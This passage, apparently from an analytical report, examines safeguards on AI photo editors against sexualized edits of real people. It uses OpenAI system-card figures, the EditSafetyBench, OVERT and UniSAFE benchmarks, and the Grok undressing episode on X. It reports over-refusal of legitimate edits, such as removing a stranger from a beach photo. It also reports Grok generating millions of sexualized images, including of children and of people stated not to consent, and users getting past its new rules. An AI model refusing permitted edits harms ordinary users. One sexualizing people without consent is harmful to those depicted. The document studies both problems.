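Competition may well explain the timing of the new rules, but it isn't evidence of whether they are better than the old ones. The objection about opt-outs is harder to answer, and it is stronger for private people than for celebrities. A commenter on Jang's essay asked about opt-outs for "normal" figures. A list of names can help a film star, because a model can draw the star from memory. It can't draw the colleague in request 4 that way, and her face comes from the uploaded photo. To honour an opt-out from her, OpenAI would have to compare uploaded faces with a register of faces, and she would have to sign up before anyone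 misused her picture.

Jang's argument about lost value applies well to requests 1, 2 and 3. It applies less well to sexualized manipulation, where the worst case actually happens, and she never proposed allowing that. Edits in between are harder to judge. Making yourself look heavier in a photo is harmless, but doing the same to a colleague and passing the photo round the office is bullying. OpenAI conceded in the addendum that users could find ways to harass someone that only the target would recognise, and it offered a way to report them. Precise rules also need precise filters, and Jang credited the new policy partly to better technical tools.

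### The 2025 scores

The addendum reports how often the system produced forbidden pictures and how often it refused allowed requests, which shows the tradeoff between the two errors at the time. Vetted outside testers tried to get forbidden pictures out of the system, and OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test. It built a second test from AI-generated conversations and a third from text prompts that reflected real use. An automated grader then checked the results for both kinds of error.

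OpenAI ran each test twice. The first run used only the filters that block a prompt or a finished image. The second added the chat model, which can decline a request before it calls the image generator. The table converts OpenAI's scores into error rates.

| Test | Unsafe output, filters only | Unsafe output, chat refusals added | Over-refusal, filters only | Over-refusal, chat refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
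| Outside testers, all topics | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| AI-written conversations, all topics | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Text prompts reflecting real use | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Outside testers, erotic content | 2.9% | 2.1% | 8.8% | 11.6% |
| AI-written conversations, erotic content | 1.0% | 0.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% |

On the outside testers' conversations, the chat model's refusals cut unsafe output by 1.6 percentage points and raised over-refusal by 8.5 points. If both rates are shares of the same conversations, that tradeoff is worthwhile only if an unsafe picture is more than five times as bad as a wrongly refused one. For erotic content, the rise in over-refusal was about three and a half times the drop in unsafe output. OpenAI had a reasonable case for accepting this, since the unsafe output could include fabricated nudes of real people.

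The low over-refusal on real-use prompts is encouraging, but the test used only text, with no uploaded photos, so it is weak evidence about photo editing. OpenAI drew the test's examples from its safety categories, so the 7.1% is not the share of ordinary users who received something forbidden. All these scores are for a system that OpenAI has since replaced.

### The four checks in Images 2.5

OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.5 on 8 September 2026. By then people were making more than 3 billion images a week with its image models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). The model comes in two versions, and Willison (2026), in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, quotes OpenAI's advice to choose Sunburst where precise editing matters most and Flare for fast everyday work. Both follow editing instructions more reliably than Images 2.0, released in April, and keep the people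 in a photo looking more like themselves. The closer likeness is useful to a family editing a wedding picture, but it would also make a fabricated nude more convincing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) lists sexual deepfakes of real people among the risks of the added realism.

The system card describes these safeguards:

1. Refusal before generation. A language model compares the request with OpenAI's policies, and a request that breaks them never reaches the image model.
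2. A check on the inputs. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, examines the text and any uploaded pictures. It can interpret images as well as words, and its training taught it to reason about the user's intent and about written policies. If any input breaks the rules, generation stops.
3. Combined analysis. The system considers the uploaded picture and the instruction together to catch malicious edits.
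4. A check on the output. The safety reasoning model examines the finished picture before the user sees it and can block it.

The combined analysis of image and text is the most important of these for photo editing, because neither a portrait of a colleague nor an instruction to put someone in a bikini breaks a rule by itself. OpenAI's description of the Images 2.0 safeguards lists text checks, image checks and an output check, but not the combined analysis.

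Pictures that pass OpenAI's checks carry metadata and an invisible watermark. These may help someone establish later that a picture came from OpenAI, but they don't prevent anyone from making it.

The four checks combine intent-based and capability-based controls, but none of them verifies whether the person pictured agreed. OpenAI has tried consent-based controls on likenesses in its Sora video app, but the card lists nothing similar for photos. The stack can therefore refuse both bikini requests, grant both, or guess at consent from clues such as an office lanyard or a mocking tone.

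### The beach photo, step by step

Suppose that a woman uploads a holiday picture of herself and two friends in swimwear and types "remove the man behind us".

The first check should let this through. If she identifies the stranger by his clothes, though, her request could be mistaken for one to undress him, because "remove the man in the red trunks" and "remove the man's red trunks" share nearly all their words. A language model will usually tell them apart but a blocklist of words would not, which is one reason for OpenAI to use a language model here.

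The input check is riskier because the uploaded photo already shows a lot of bare skin. A model that judges only the upload has to decide whether three women in bikinis count as sexual content. A public beach may also have children in the background, and under the 2025 rules a child in the photo would have stopped the edit if the classifier noticed. The 2026 card mentions extra monitoring around minors but doesn't state the current rule on editing photos that include them.

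The combined analysis should clear her completely, because the instruction leaves all three bodies unchanged. But OpenAI presents this step as a way of catching bad edits and doesn't say whether it can overrule the input check. According to the card, any input that breaks policy stops the process, so a photo that looks suspicious may be blocked even if the instruction is innocent.

The finished picture that reaches the output check again shows three women in swimwear. Comparing it with the original would show that nobody is more exposed than before, but the card says only that the monitor examines the final image. An editor may also repaint people the user never mentioned, and DALL·E 3's early behavior suggests how that can go wrong. If the editor gives a friend a skimpier bikini, blocking the image is correct, but the user won't know why her request failed.

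Something like this may have happened in spring 2025. In a thread called *Image Generation* on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complained that the editor would reject a request to remove a man from the background of vacation photos if the user's girlfriend had her shins exposed. The user thought the filter reacted to what the output showed and ignored the requested change, and was annoyed at paying 37 cents for a refused edit. Another user replied that OpenAI keeps its moderation secret and that the explanation was speculation. This is one angry customer's account of a system several versions old, so it doesn't show how often such refusals happened.

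### Why extra checks push the two errors apart

Each check can stop a request, and a legitimate request has to get past all of them. Suppose that check i misses a share mᵢ of abusive requests and wrongly stops a share rᵢ of legitimate ones. If the checks make their mistakes independently, then with four of them

missed abuse = m₁ × m₂ × m₃ × m₄

over-refusal = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)(1 − r₄)

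Four independent checks that each miss 30% of abuse would together miss only 0.8%. If each also wrongly blocked 2% of legitimate requests, together they would block 7.8%. Layering checks is an easy way to catch more abuse, but each added check also blocks a few more legitimate requests.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports how many rule-breaking images its checks would catch, but has no matching numbers for legitimate requests. OpenAI collected 3,112 images made from prompts designed to break its rules, and its grader judged that 685 of them did. The image check would have caught 598 of the 685 and the prompt check 529, including 60 that the image check would have missed. Together they would have caught 658 and missed 27, or 3.9%. If their errors were independent, they would have missed about 20, so the two checks missed slightly more of the same images than chance would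 predict.

### Biological checks on the same pictures

The same safety reasoning model also checks for biological content. When OpenAI tested Images 2.0 in April, it asked the image model for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make toxins or other dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert found that a few were accurate enough to be of some help. OpenAI decided to treat Images 2.0 as if it had high biological capability.

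For Images 2.5, OpenAI adapted the biology and cybersecurity tests it gives to language models. The image model had to write its reasoning and answer in a picture, and OpenAI graded the answer. Neither Sunburst nor Flare reached the "High" threshold in either field, but OpenAI kept the biological safeguards as a precaution. The reasoning model blocks uploads and outputs that break the biological policy. Other automated systems and human reviewers look for patterns of misuse, and OpenAI may suspend the accounts behind them.

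The inequality from the biology section supports this precaution, which does little harm to ordinary users because few of them will ever want a picture that resembles instructions for making a toxin. A similarly cautious rule for swimwear would block ordinary beach photos.

### How Images 2.5 did on prompts meant to break it

OpenAI tested the complete system with prompts it had designed to produce forbidden images. For each prompt, it recorded whether the system made a safe picture, blocked the request or showed an unsafe picture.

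| Prompts and model | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories, Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| All categories, Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| All categories, Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Sexual content, Images 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |
| Sexual content, Images 2.5 Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Sexual content, Images 2.5 Flare | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% |

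Sexual prompts had different results from everything else in the test. Sunburst usually responded to prompts for hateful or political material with something harmless, and the safe share was 87.7% for hate and 90.4% for politics. For sexual prompts it was 10.4%, and the system blocked 99.4% of the rest. The card doesn't separate early refusals from images blocked after generation, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how many unsafe images the model generated. Protection against sexual content still depends mostly on the filters, which should worry anyone planning to release a comparable model without them.

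Images 2.0 had a "thinking" mode that reasoned before generating an image and often turned an abusive request into an acceptable picture. In the April test, 6.7% of its images broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode. The filters caught a smaller share of the thinking mode's rule-breaking images (87.5% against 96.1%), so the share of safe outcomes was almost the same, at 99.2% for the thinking mode and 99.1% for the standard mode. OpenAI did not break these results down by category.

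The fourfold drop from 2.07% to 0.52% rests on very few pictures. The sexual-content percentages fit a set of 193 prompts, on which Images 2.0 would have shown four unsafe images and Sunburst one. OpenAI compared the models with McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts on which two models had different outcomes and calculates how likely a split at least that uneven would be if both were equally likely to fail. If Sunburst's one failure was on a prompt that Images 2.0 also failed, the models differ on three prompts, and Images 2.0 failed all three. Chance would produce a split that uneven with probability 2 × (½)³ = 0.25, well above the usual cut-off of 0.05. OpenAI reports that no difference in unsafe images shown, in any category, was statistically significant at that cut-off. With one failure in 193, Sunburst's true failure rate on similar prompts could also plausibly be almost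 3%.

The test set was also fixed, while people who want these pictures change their approach when one fails. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that automated labels can be wrong. No row specifically measures sexualized manipulation of real people. The sexual category doesn't separate real people from invented ones, and "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" are under "Other", together with religious satire and jailbreak attempts. In that category, Sunburst showed unsafe images for 1.64% of prompts and Images 2.0 for 2.08%.

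The largest gap is in over-refusal, the rejection of legitimate requests. OpenAI published rates for it in 2025, but neither of its 2026 cards has one. A system that refused every request would produce no unsafe pictures, so the 2026 results can't show whether OpenAI has become better at telling a legitimate edit to a beach photo from a request to put a colleague in a bikini. Even if the current system wrongly refused only 0.7% of legitimate requests, the lowest rate in the 2025 tests with all safeguards on, then at 3 billion requests a week it would turn away about 21 million of them. Outsiders who want a figure for OpenAI's editors have to measure it themselves, as Yang and colleagues did for gpt-image-1-mini.

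## What a benchmark of editing systems found about refusals

EditSafetyBench, a test by Yang and colleagues, counts both the harmful requests that get through and the wrongful refusals, which OpenAI's 2026 system cards leave out. The systems it tests receive a picture and an instruction, so its results are more relevant to the six requests than those of a test that uses only text prompts.

### Nine instructions for every picture

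The researchers took their pictures from UnsafeBench, an existing collection of safe and unsafe images. It covers 11 risk categories from OpenAI's content policy: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, politics, public health and spam. The researchers scored the pictures for risk with OpenAI's moderation tool. To keep out arguable cases, they chose the safe pictures with the lowest scores and the unsafe pictures with the highest. They used 30 safe and 30 unsafe pictures from each category, 660 in total. Half were made by people and half by AI. The average score was 0.0009 for the safe pictures and 0.3255 for the unsafe ones.

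This makes the labels reliable, but it probably also removes the pictures that are hardest to judge. An automated scorer would not rate a crowded beach with people in swimwear as clearly safe or clearly unsafe, and requests 2, 3 and 4 all involve swimwear.

The benchmark pairs every picture with the same nine instructions, for 5,940 pairs in total. Three instructions are neutral: improve the quality, adjust the brightness, or crop the picture. Three reduce risk, for example by blurring "sensitive, private, or identifying visual details". Three are unsafe in intent: make unsafe content prominent, add unsafe elements, or make unsafe content persuasive. The paper gives only summaries of these last three. Because the wording never changes, any difference in how a system treats safe and unsafe pictures has to come from the pictures.

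The researchers sent all 5,940 pairs to four systems, for 23,760 requests in total:

- **Gemini** is Google's gemini-2.5-flash-image, the Nano-Banana editor that Apple's team used to build its dataset.
- **GPT** is OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini.
- **Qwen API** is Alibaba's online editing service.
- **Qwen Local** is the model behind Alibaba's service, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, without the service around it. It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it.

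### What the three measures count

A system could allow a request, refuse it or return an error. The researchers retried requests that failed for technical reasons, which eliminated all errors from Gemini and GPT. Some errors from Alibaba's service persisted, and nobody outside the company can tell whether a safety filter caused them, so the measures count both refusals and errors as blocks.

- **Safe over-refusal** is the share of benign edits that a system blocks. Benign edits are neutral edits to safe pictures and risk-reducing edits to any picture. Lower is better.
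- **Unsafe-intent refusal** is the share of unsafe-intent edits that a system blocks, whatever the picture shows. Higher is better.
- **Unsafe-neutral refusal** is the share of neutral edits to unsafe pictures that a system blocks. The researchers treat higher as better here too, but they call this debatable. Brightening a violent photo adds no new harm, while improving the quality of a hateful or sexual one may help it spread.

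Each pair counts towards exactly one measure.

| System | Safe over-refusal | Unsafe-intent refusal | Unsafe-neutral refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 14.0% | 87.1% | 24.2% |
| GPT | 11.5% | 81.6% | 22.4% |
| Qwen API | 4.7% | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| Qwen Local | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Gemini and GPT blocked most of the requests with harmful wording but let through about three quarters of the neutral edits to harmful pictures. They also blocked more than one in ten benign edits.

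### Wording outweighs the picture

The next table splits the results by picture and instruction. The moderation score is the rating that OpenAI's moderation tool gave to the picture and instruction together.

| Picture | Instruction | Moderation score | Gemini's block rate | GPT's block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Neutral | 0.013 | 10.6% | 6.8% |
| Safe | Risk-reducing | 0.017 | 11.2% | 7.2% |
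| Safe | Unsafe intent | 0.113 | 86.9% | 81.5% |
| Unsafe | Neutral | 0.195 | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Unsafe | Risk-reducing | 0.219 | 20.2% | 20.5% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe intent | 0.321 | 87.3% | 81.7% |

When the instruction was unsafe, the block rates for safe and unsafe pictures differed by only 0.4 percentage points for Gemini and 0.2 for GPT. When the instruction was neutral, both systems blocked unsafe pictures 14 to 16 points more often than safe ones.

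Gemini and GPT blocked unsafe instructions on safe pictures more than three times as often as neutral instructions on unsafe pictures. OpenAI's moderation tool, however, rated an unsafe picture with a neutral instruction as riskier than a safe picture with an unsafe instruction, at 0.195 against 0.113.

GPT's responses to two instructions suggest that it was reacting to vocabulary. Both had unsafe intent, and the moderation tool gave their text the same score, 0.063. GPT refused one every time and allowed the other for 33% of the pictures. Yang and colleagues suspect that a particular word in the refused instruction triggered the filter.

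The researchers' explanation looks more likely than a more charitable one. GPT always refused the instruction to add new unsafe elements but sometimes allowed the one to put more emphasis on unsafe content, which could be because a safe picture has no unsafe content to emphasise. If that were the reason, GPT would have allowed a larger share of unsafe-intent edits on safe pictures than on unsafe ones, but the two shares were almost exactly the same.

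Giving more weight to the words of a request than to the picture works for the beach photo but not for the colleague's, because the request for a bikini sounds harmless.

Alibaba's online service did the opposite. Yang and colleagues' numbers suggest that it filters pictures, though they read the results as basic text filtering. The service blocked 11% to 12% of edits to unsafe pictures, whatever the instruction, and about 2% of edits to safe ones. Nearly half of its blocks on unsafe pictures were in the sexual category. Qwen Local blocked nothing, so Alibaba must have added the filter around the model.

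### Sexual pictures and the request to blur a leak

Instructions to blur harmful details barely lowered the block rate in the test, though they ought to lower it about as sharply as unsafe instructions raise it. On unsafe pictures, Gemini blocked 24.2% of neutral edits and 20.2% of risk-reducing ones, and GPT blocked 22.4% and 20.5%. Unsafe instructions, by contrast, led to blocks even when the picture was harmless. These results suggest that editors may refuse request 6, in which someone asks to blur a leaked nude.

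The refusal rate for request 6 is probably higher than one in five, because that figure is an average over 11 categories and the systems were strictest about sexual pictures. Across all nine instructions, Gemini allowed 65.2% of edits to safe pictures in the sexual category and 24.4% of edits to unsafe ones. GPT allowed 60.4% and 14.8%. In most other categories the gap between safe and unsafe pictures was small, and sometimes the systems allowed a larger share of edits to the unsafe ones. In the hate category, for example, GPT allowed 65.9% of edits to safe pictures and 68.1% of edits to unsafe ones. It also allowed 70.4% of edits to unsafe political pictures, compared with 34.8% for Gemini.

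Yang and colleagues think the sexual category is different because companies have used nudity classifiers for more than a decade. Whether a picture is hateful or politically harmful depends more on context, so it is harder to detect from the pixels.

The paper doesn't give a separate figure for risk-reducing edits to sexual pictures, but its rates set a lower limit on the share blocked. Thirty unsafe pictures with nine instructions each make 270 requests, 90 of them risk-reducing. GPT allowed 40 of the 270. Even if all 40 were risk-reducing, it blocked at least 50 of the 90, or 56%. If it treated neutral and risk-reducing instructions about equally, as it did across all categories, it blocked at least 78% of the risk-reducing ones. The same calculation for Gemini gives at least 27%, or at least 63% with the same assumption. GPT was therefore more likely to refuse than to help a victim who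 asked it to cover up a leaked picture.

Being strict about nude uploads does little to prevent the main abuse at issue here. Someone who wants to digitally undress a colleague starts with a clothed photo, which a check on the upload will rate as safe. The check would be more useful against request 5 if the user also uploaded a nude body to put the ex-partner's face on.

### Over-refusal depends on which requests a test includes

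Even the safe pictures in EditSafetyBench have themes close to one of the risk categories. For comparison, Yang and colleagues ran the nine instructions on 200 pictures unrelated to any risk category, taken from MagicBrush, a dataset of real images for instruction-based editing. Over-refusal on these pictures was 3.6% for Gemini and 0.7% for GPT.

The paper compares these rates with the overall rates of 14.0% and 11.5%, which makes the fall look larger than it was. The overall rates include risk-reducing edits to unsafe pictures, while the 200 ordinary photos are all safe. Gemini's 14.0% is the average of three rates in the table above: 10.6% for neutral edits to safe pictures, 11.2% for risk-reducing edits to safe pictures, and 20.2% for risk-reducing edits to unsafe pictures. A fair comparison uses only safe pictures, where over-refusal fell from about 10.9% to 3.6% for Gemini and from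 about 7.0% to 0.7% for GPT.

Gemini was three times as likely to wrongly refuse to edit a harmless picture with a risky theme as an ordinary photo, and GPT was ten times as likely. The beach photo probably belongs with the risky themes.

GPT was also more lenient towards unsafe instructions when the photos were ordinary. It blocked 68.5% of unsafe-intent edits to them, compared with 81.6% in the main test, while Gemini blocked 88.8%. The researchers recorded each system's decision but did not judge the finished picture, so some of the edits GPT allowed may have been harmless. For example, an instruction to emphasise the unsafe content in a photo of a kitchen may change little.

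Earlier work on image generators found much higher rates of over-refusal because it used prompts chosen to trigger it. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, tested models that generate images from text and accept no uploads. They used an AI model to write prompts that sound harmful but aren't, and kept 4,600 that another model tended to refuse. They also wrote 1,785 harmful prompts for comparison. On a sample of the harmless prompts, the average refusal rate ranged from 2.0% for Stable Diffusion 3.5, an open-weight model with only a basic output filter, to 51.7% for DALL·E 3 inside ChatGPT.

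Harmless prompts with a sexual theme were a particular problem. Google's Imagen 3 refused 68.0% of them, FLUX1.1-Pro refused 62.0%, and DALL·E 3 refused between 34% and 37%. All of these systems refused at least 98.5% of the harmful sexual prompts. These figures are useful for comparing systems, but they don't show how often an ordinary user should expect a refusal, because the researchers selected prompts that were likely to provoke one. The systems that responded more safely to harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly).

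The models in OVERT are old by now, but its results for DALL·E 3 still matter for editors. DALL·E 3 refused 18.5% of the harmless prompts through OpenAI's API and 51.7% in ChatGPT. Cheng and colleagues guess that OpenAI set stricter rules for the general public. EditSafetyBench used APIs, so people using Google's or OpenAI's own apps may have seen different refusal rates.

Refusing more prompts doesn't always mean protecting people better. In OVERT's category for illegal activities, DALL·E 3 inside ChatGPT refused 74.0% of harmless prompts and 67.0% of harmful ones. The gap was wider for FLUX1.1-Pro, which refused 72.5% of harmless prompts and 58.4% of harmful ones. Filters this poor could improve by refusing fewer harmless prompts and more harmful ones at the same time.

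In *SafeEditor*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) used the OVERT prompts to compare four existing filters, which wrongly flagged between 0.83% and 31.42% of harmless cases. The researchers' own system inspects the finished picture and repairs anything that looks unsafe, in up to three rounds, instead of refusing. They report that it wrongly rejected only 0.13% of harmless cases.

That number overstates the method's success, because a harmless picture counts as a success even if the system altered it for no reason. Needless alterations may be tolerable in an invented scene, but they are a different kind of failure in a holiday photo, where a woman who wants a stranger removed doesn't want her friends' clothes changed.

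### When neither the picture nor the words look harmful

The nine instructions in EditSafetyBench have to fit every picture, so none of them changes a person's clothes, pose or companions, which are the changes that make up sexualized manipulation. Fontana and colleagues sorted the Grok conversations by type of edit and found that 28.4% involved putting the person into a specific costume and 25.5% fell into a category for added props and visual effects. They argue that a safeguard has to consider the photo of the person, any other pictures, the requested change and the cumulative effect together. EditSafetyBench can't test whether a system does this.

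In *UniSAFE* (March 2026), Lee, Cho and colleagues started from descriptions of 781 harmful pictures and worked backwards to inputs that look harmless separately but could produce the harmful picture when a system combines them. Three AI models then judged each finished picture, with instructions to flag any forbidden content "regardless of intent", which makes this a capability-based standard. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.962 with those of three human annotators.

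When editing one picture, OpenAI's GPT-5 produced harmful results in 29.0% of cases and Gemini 2.5 in 51.6%. When they combined two pictures, the rates were 34.8% and 43.5%. The same Gemini model, gemini-2.5-flash-image, blocked 87.1% of the unsafe-intent edits in EditSafetyBench. The two studies use different pictures and categories and count different things, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, the contrast is what one would expect if the editor reacts mainly to bad wording, stopping people who state a harmful purpose but doing much worse when the request sounds innocent.

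Lee and colleagues found that models were relatively robust against sexual content and weaker on violence and on dangerous or illegal activities, so the overall rates probably overstate the problem for sexual images.

UniSAFE also has a bias that may affect its comparison of Gemini with GPT-5. The researchers used Gemini's editor to make the input pictures and dropped any scenario for which it refused, so every remaining scenario had already passed Gemini's safeguards once. This could make Gemini look worse than it would on a neutral set of scenarios.

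UniSAFE contains no harmless requests, so it can't measure over-refusal. Most of GPT-5's harmless outcomes on it were refusals. EditSafetyBench reports both over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests, but for a narrower set of instructions.

Neither benchmark tests who is in the picture or whether that person agreed. UniSAFE's sexual categories cover explicit nudity, sexual acts, and sexual violence or exploitation, so its judges would probably pass a convincing picture of a colleague in a bikini. Its input pictures are also AI-generated, so the test put no real person at risk and could not involve consent. EditSafetyBench's labels can't distinguish the shopper from the colleague. A model could get a perfect score on either benchmark and still grant request 4 every time.

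Both commercial editors in EditSafetyBench are past their planned retirement dates. Google Cloud's *Model versions* lists 2 October 2026 for gemini-2.5-flash-image, and OpenAI scheduled the shutdown of gpt-image-1-mini for 1 December. OpenAI recommends replacing it with the two versions of GPT-Image-2.6, which it released on 4 November, according to its *Changelog*. Google now offers Nano Banana 2.1.

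Newer editors may well do better. The combined analysis of picture and instruction that OpenAI describes for Images 2.5 targets the weakness found in the benchmark, which Yang and colleagues designed so that others can rerun it as systems change. But wrongful refusals still occur. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for designing interactive stories, includes a case in which GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital, though one case doesn't show how common the problem is.

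### How many blocked requests are abusive?

A company that knows its filter's error rates still doesn't know how many of the people it blocks meant any harm. That depends on the base rate, which is the share of all requests that are abusive before any filter acts. Let p be the base rate, t the catch rate (the share of abusive requests that the filter blocks) and f the over-refusal rate. Of all requests, a share pt is abusive and blocked, and a share (1 − p)f is legitimate and blocked. The abusive share of blocked requests is therefore

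pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The following table applies this to 100,000 requests, with Gemini's 87.1% as the catch rate throughout.

| Base rate p | Over-refusal f | Abusive requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked | Abusive share of blocks | Abusive requests allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.6% | 871 | 3,564 | about 20% | 129 |
| 1% | 14% | 871 | 13,860 | about 6% | 129 |
| 73% | 3.6% | 63,583 | 972 | about 98% | 9,417 |

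The 1% is an assumption for a popular general-purpose editor. The 73% is the share of requests that were sexual among those AI Forensics monitored on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, for *Unmoderated by Design* (2026). Not all of those were abusive. If only requests to undress or otherwise sexualize a person count as abusive, the base rate is about 61%, and abusive requests still make up about 97% of blocks.

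These figures are illustrations, not estimates for any real service. The 87.1% catch rate covers all 11 risk categories and comes from openly bad instructions. UniSAFE's results suggest the rate could be much lower for sexualized manipulation requested in innocent-sounding words. The 3.6% comes from six generic instructions on 200 photos, and the 14% includes refusals to blur unsafe pictures.

The differences between the rows are still large enough to matter. At a base rate of 1%, four out of five blocked users did nothing wrong, even though the filter allows about 96% of legitimate requests, because legitimate requests far outnumber abusive ones. A company that suspended accounts after a single block would mostly punish innocent people. This filter's blocks are more often right than wrong only if the base rate is above f / (f + t), which is about 4%.

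On a site where 73% of requests are abusive, nearly every block would be correct, but more than a quarter of the requests the filter allowed (9,417 of 35,445) would also be abusive. The same filter can be too strict for a family photo app and far too weak for a site that attracts people who want to undress others in photos.

The same arithmetic helps in choosing between a strict filter and a lenient one. On the 200 ordinary photos, Gemini blocked 88.8% of unsafe-intent edits and 3.6% of benign ones, while GPT blocked 68.5% and 0.7%. If 1% of 100,000 requests were abusive, Gemini would wrongly block 3,564 legitimate edits and miss 112 abusive ones, while GPT would wrongly block 693 and miss 315. Gemini would stop 203 more abusive edits but block 2,871 more legitimate ones, or about 14 for each additional abusive edit stopped. Gemini's settings are therefore preferable if a fabricated nude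 does more than 14 times the harm of a refused holiday edit, and most people pictured in such a nude would say that it does.

As abuse gets rarer, stopping each extra abusive edit means refusing more legitimate ones. If one request in a thousand were abusive, it would mean refusing about 143.

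## Grok's rule on revealing clothing and the hijab tests

EditSafetyBench and UniSAFE both leave out request 4, the picture of a colleague in a bikini. Around the turn of 2026, users of X publicly made enormous numbers of requests like it. X introduced a feature for altering real photos on 29 December 2025, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made the edits and posted them on X, so outsiders could count them. X eventually adopted a rule against editing real people into revealing clothing. The rule blocks the bikini picture but not every edit that exposes someone. Tests of chatbots in October 2026 drew attention to one kind it doesn't cover, the removal of a woman's hijab.

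### Eleven days on X

Users asked Grok to undress women and children in real photos, put them in bikinis and pose them sexually, as The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) describes. The victims ranged from performers on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for adult content, to a deputy prime minister, according to Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026).

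Grok's safeguards usually blocked nude pictures but allowed users to put people from photos in revealing clothes, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Much of the abuse therefore stopped just short of nudity.

Grok's written instructions also encouraged it to fulfill requests. They banned any request that clearly aimed at the sexual exploitation of children and ranked that ban above every other instruction. But they directed Grok to "assume good intent" when users asked for images of young women, according to Briefly's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"*. An intent-based control that gives users the benefit of the doubt might work tolerably on a service where nearly everyone means well, but on X in early January most of the pictures Grok produced were sexualized.

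Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, according to a Washington Post report cited in Vergnolle (2026), *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

### How many pictures?

Three groups published estimates in January of how many sexualized images Grok was producing. Genevieve Oh, a social media and deepfake researcher, examined the images that the Grok account posted to X during 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. She found about 6,700 an hour that were sexually suggestive or "nudifying", according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). The other leading websites for such material averaged 79 an hour, so Grok produced about 85 times as many.

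The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, sampled 20,000 Grok images and used AI to help sort them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of them, or 65%, were sexualized. CCDH applied that share to the 4.6 million images Grok had made over 11 days and estimated that about 3 million were sexualized. It estimated that 23,000 of those sexualized images showed children, or one every 41 seconds according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

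| Estimate by | Period | What it counts | Total | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | about 160,000 | about 6,700 |
| The New York Times | 9 days | Sexualized images of women | at least 1.8 million of 4.4 million | about 8,300 |
| CCDH | 11 days | Sexualized images of women, men or children | about 3 million of 4.6 million | about 11,400 |

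The estimates differ less than they appear to, because Oh's estimate covers a single day, while the newspaper counted only women and describes its estimate as conservative.

Sampling error hardly matters for CCDH's total. If the sample was random, the standard error of the 65% is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 20,000), or about a third of a percentage point, so the margin of error on the 3 million is about 30,000 either way. The definition of "sexualized" and how well the AI applied it could shift the total much more. The figure for children is less certain, because 23,000 out of 4.6 million corresponds to only about 100 pictures in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and even the low end is more than one sexualized picture of a child every minute. Judging age from a picture adds further error.

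The estimates count sexualized pictures whether or not the person shown had agreed. Fontana and colleagues' study of Grok conversations suggests that few had, since users wrote as the person in the photo in only about 4% of those conversations. The estimates leave out anything people made privately with xAI's separate Grok app and website.

The 65% also gives a rough idea of the base rate on X. If 60% of requests to Grok were abusive, a filter with Gemini's 87.1% catch rate and the higher of its two over-refusal rates, 14%, would have been right about nine times out of ten when it blocked a request. X had good reason to impose a blunt rule in January, even if it hurt some legitimate users, like the shopper who wants to see herself in a bikini.

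### From a paywall to a clothing rule

X's first restriction, on 9 January, limited the feature to paying users. Fewer people could then make the pictures, but those who paid could make the same ones as before. A payment record may help police trace an abuser later, but it doesn't show whether the woman in the photo agreed.

On 14 January X announced a stronger measure, which Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, attributes to the global backlash. The new rule has two parts:

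- Grok on X would no longer edit photos to show real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". This applied worldwide.
- Grok on X would no longer generate such pictures of real people in places where they are illegal. This blocking by location covers Britain, among other countries.

Musk publicly invited users that day to try to break Grok's image moderation. Staff at The Verge could still make the blocked edits the next day, according to Matthews (2026) in The Washington Times. TechSpot reports that The Verge found the same in Britain, where the government had just claimed "vindication". The announcement did not mention xAI's standalone Grok site, and Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics told WIRED that the site still produced photorealistic nudity.

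In a later test, a reporter for The Verge found that Grok readily undressed men. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reports that he used photos of himself. Like the shopper, he had consented to the edits, so a system that could verify consent might have been right to help him. But X's rule makes no exception for consent, and Grok had no evidence that the photos were his.

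In the most damaging finding, Reuters found that Grok sexualized pictures of people even when users stated that those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). A filter normally lacks information about consent, but these users had supplied it.

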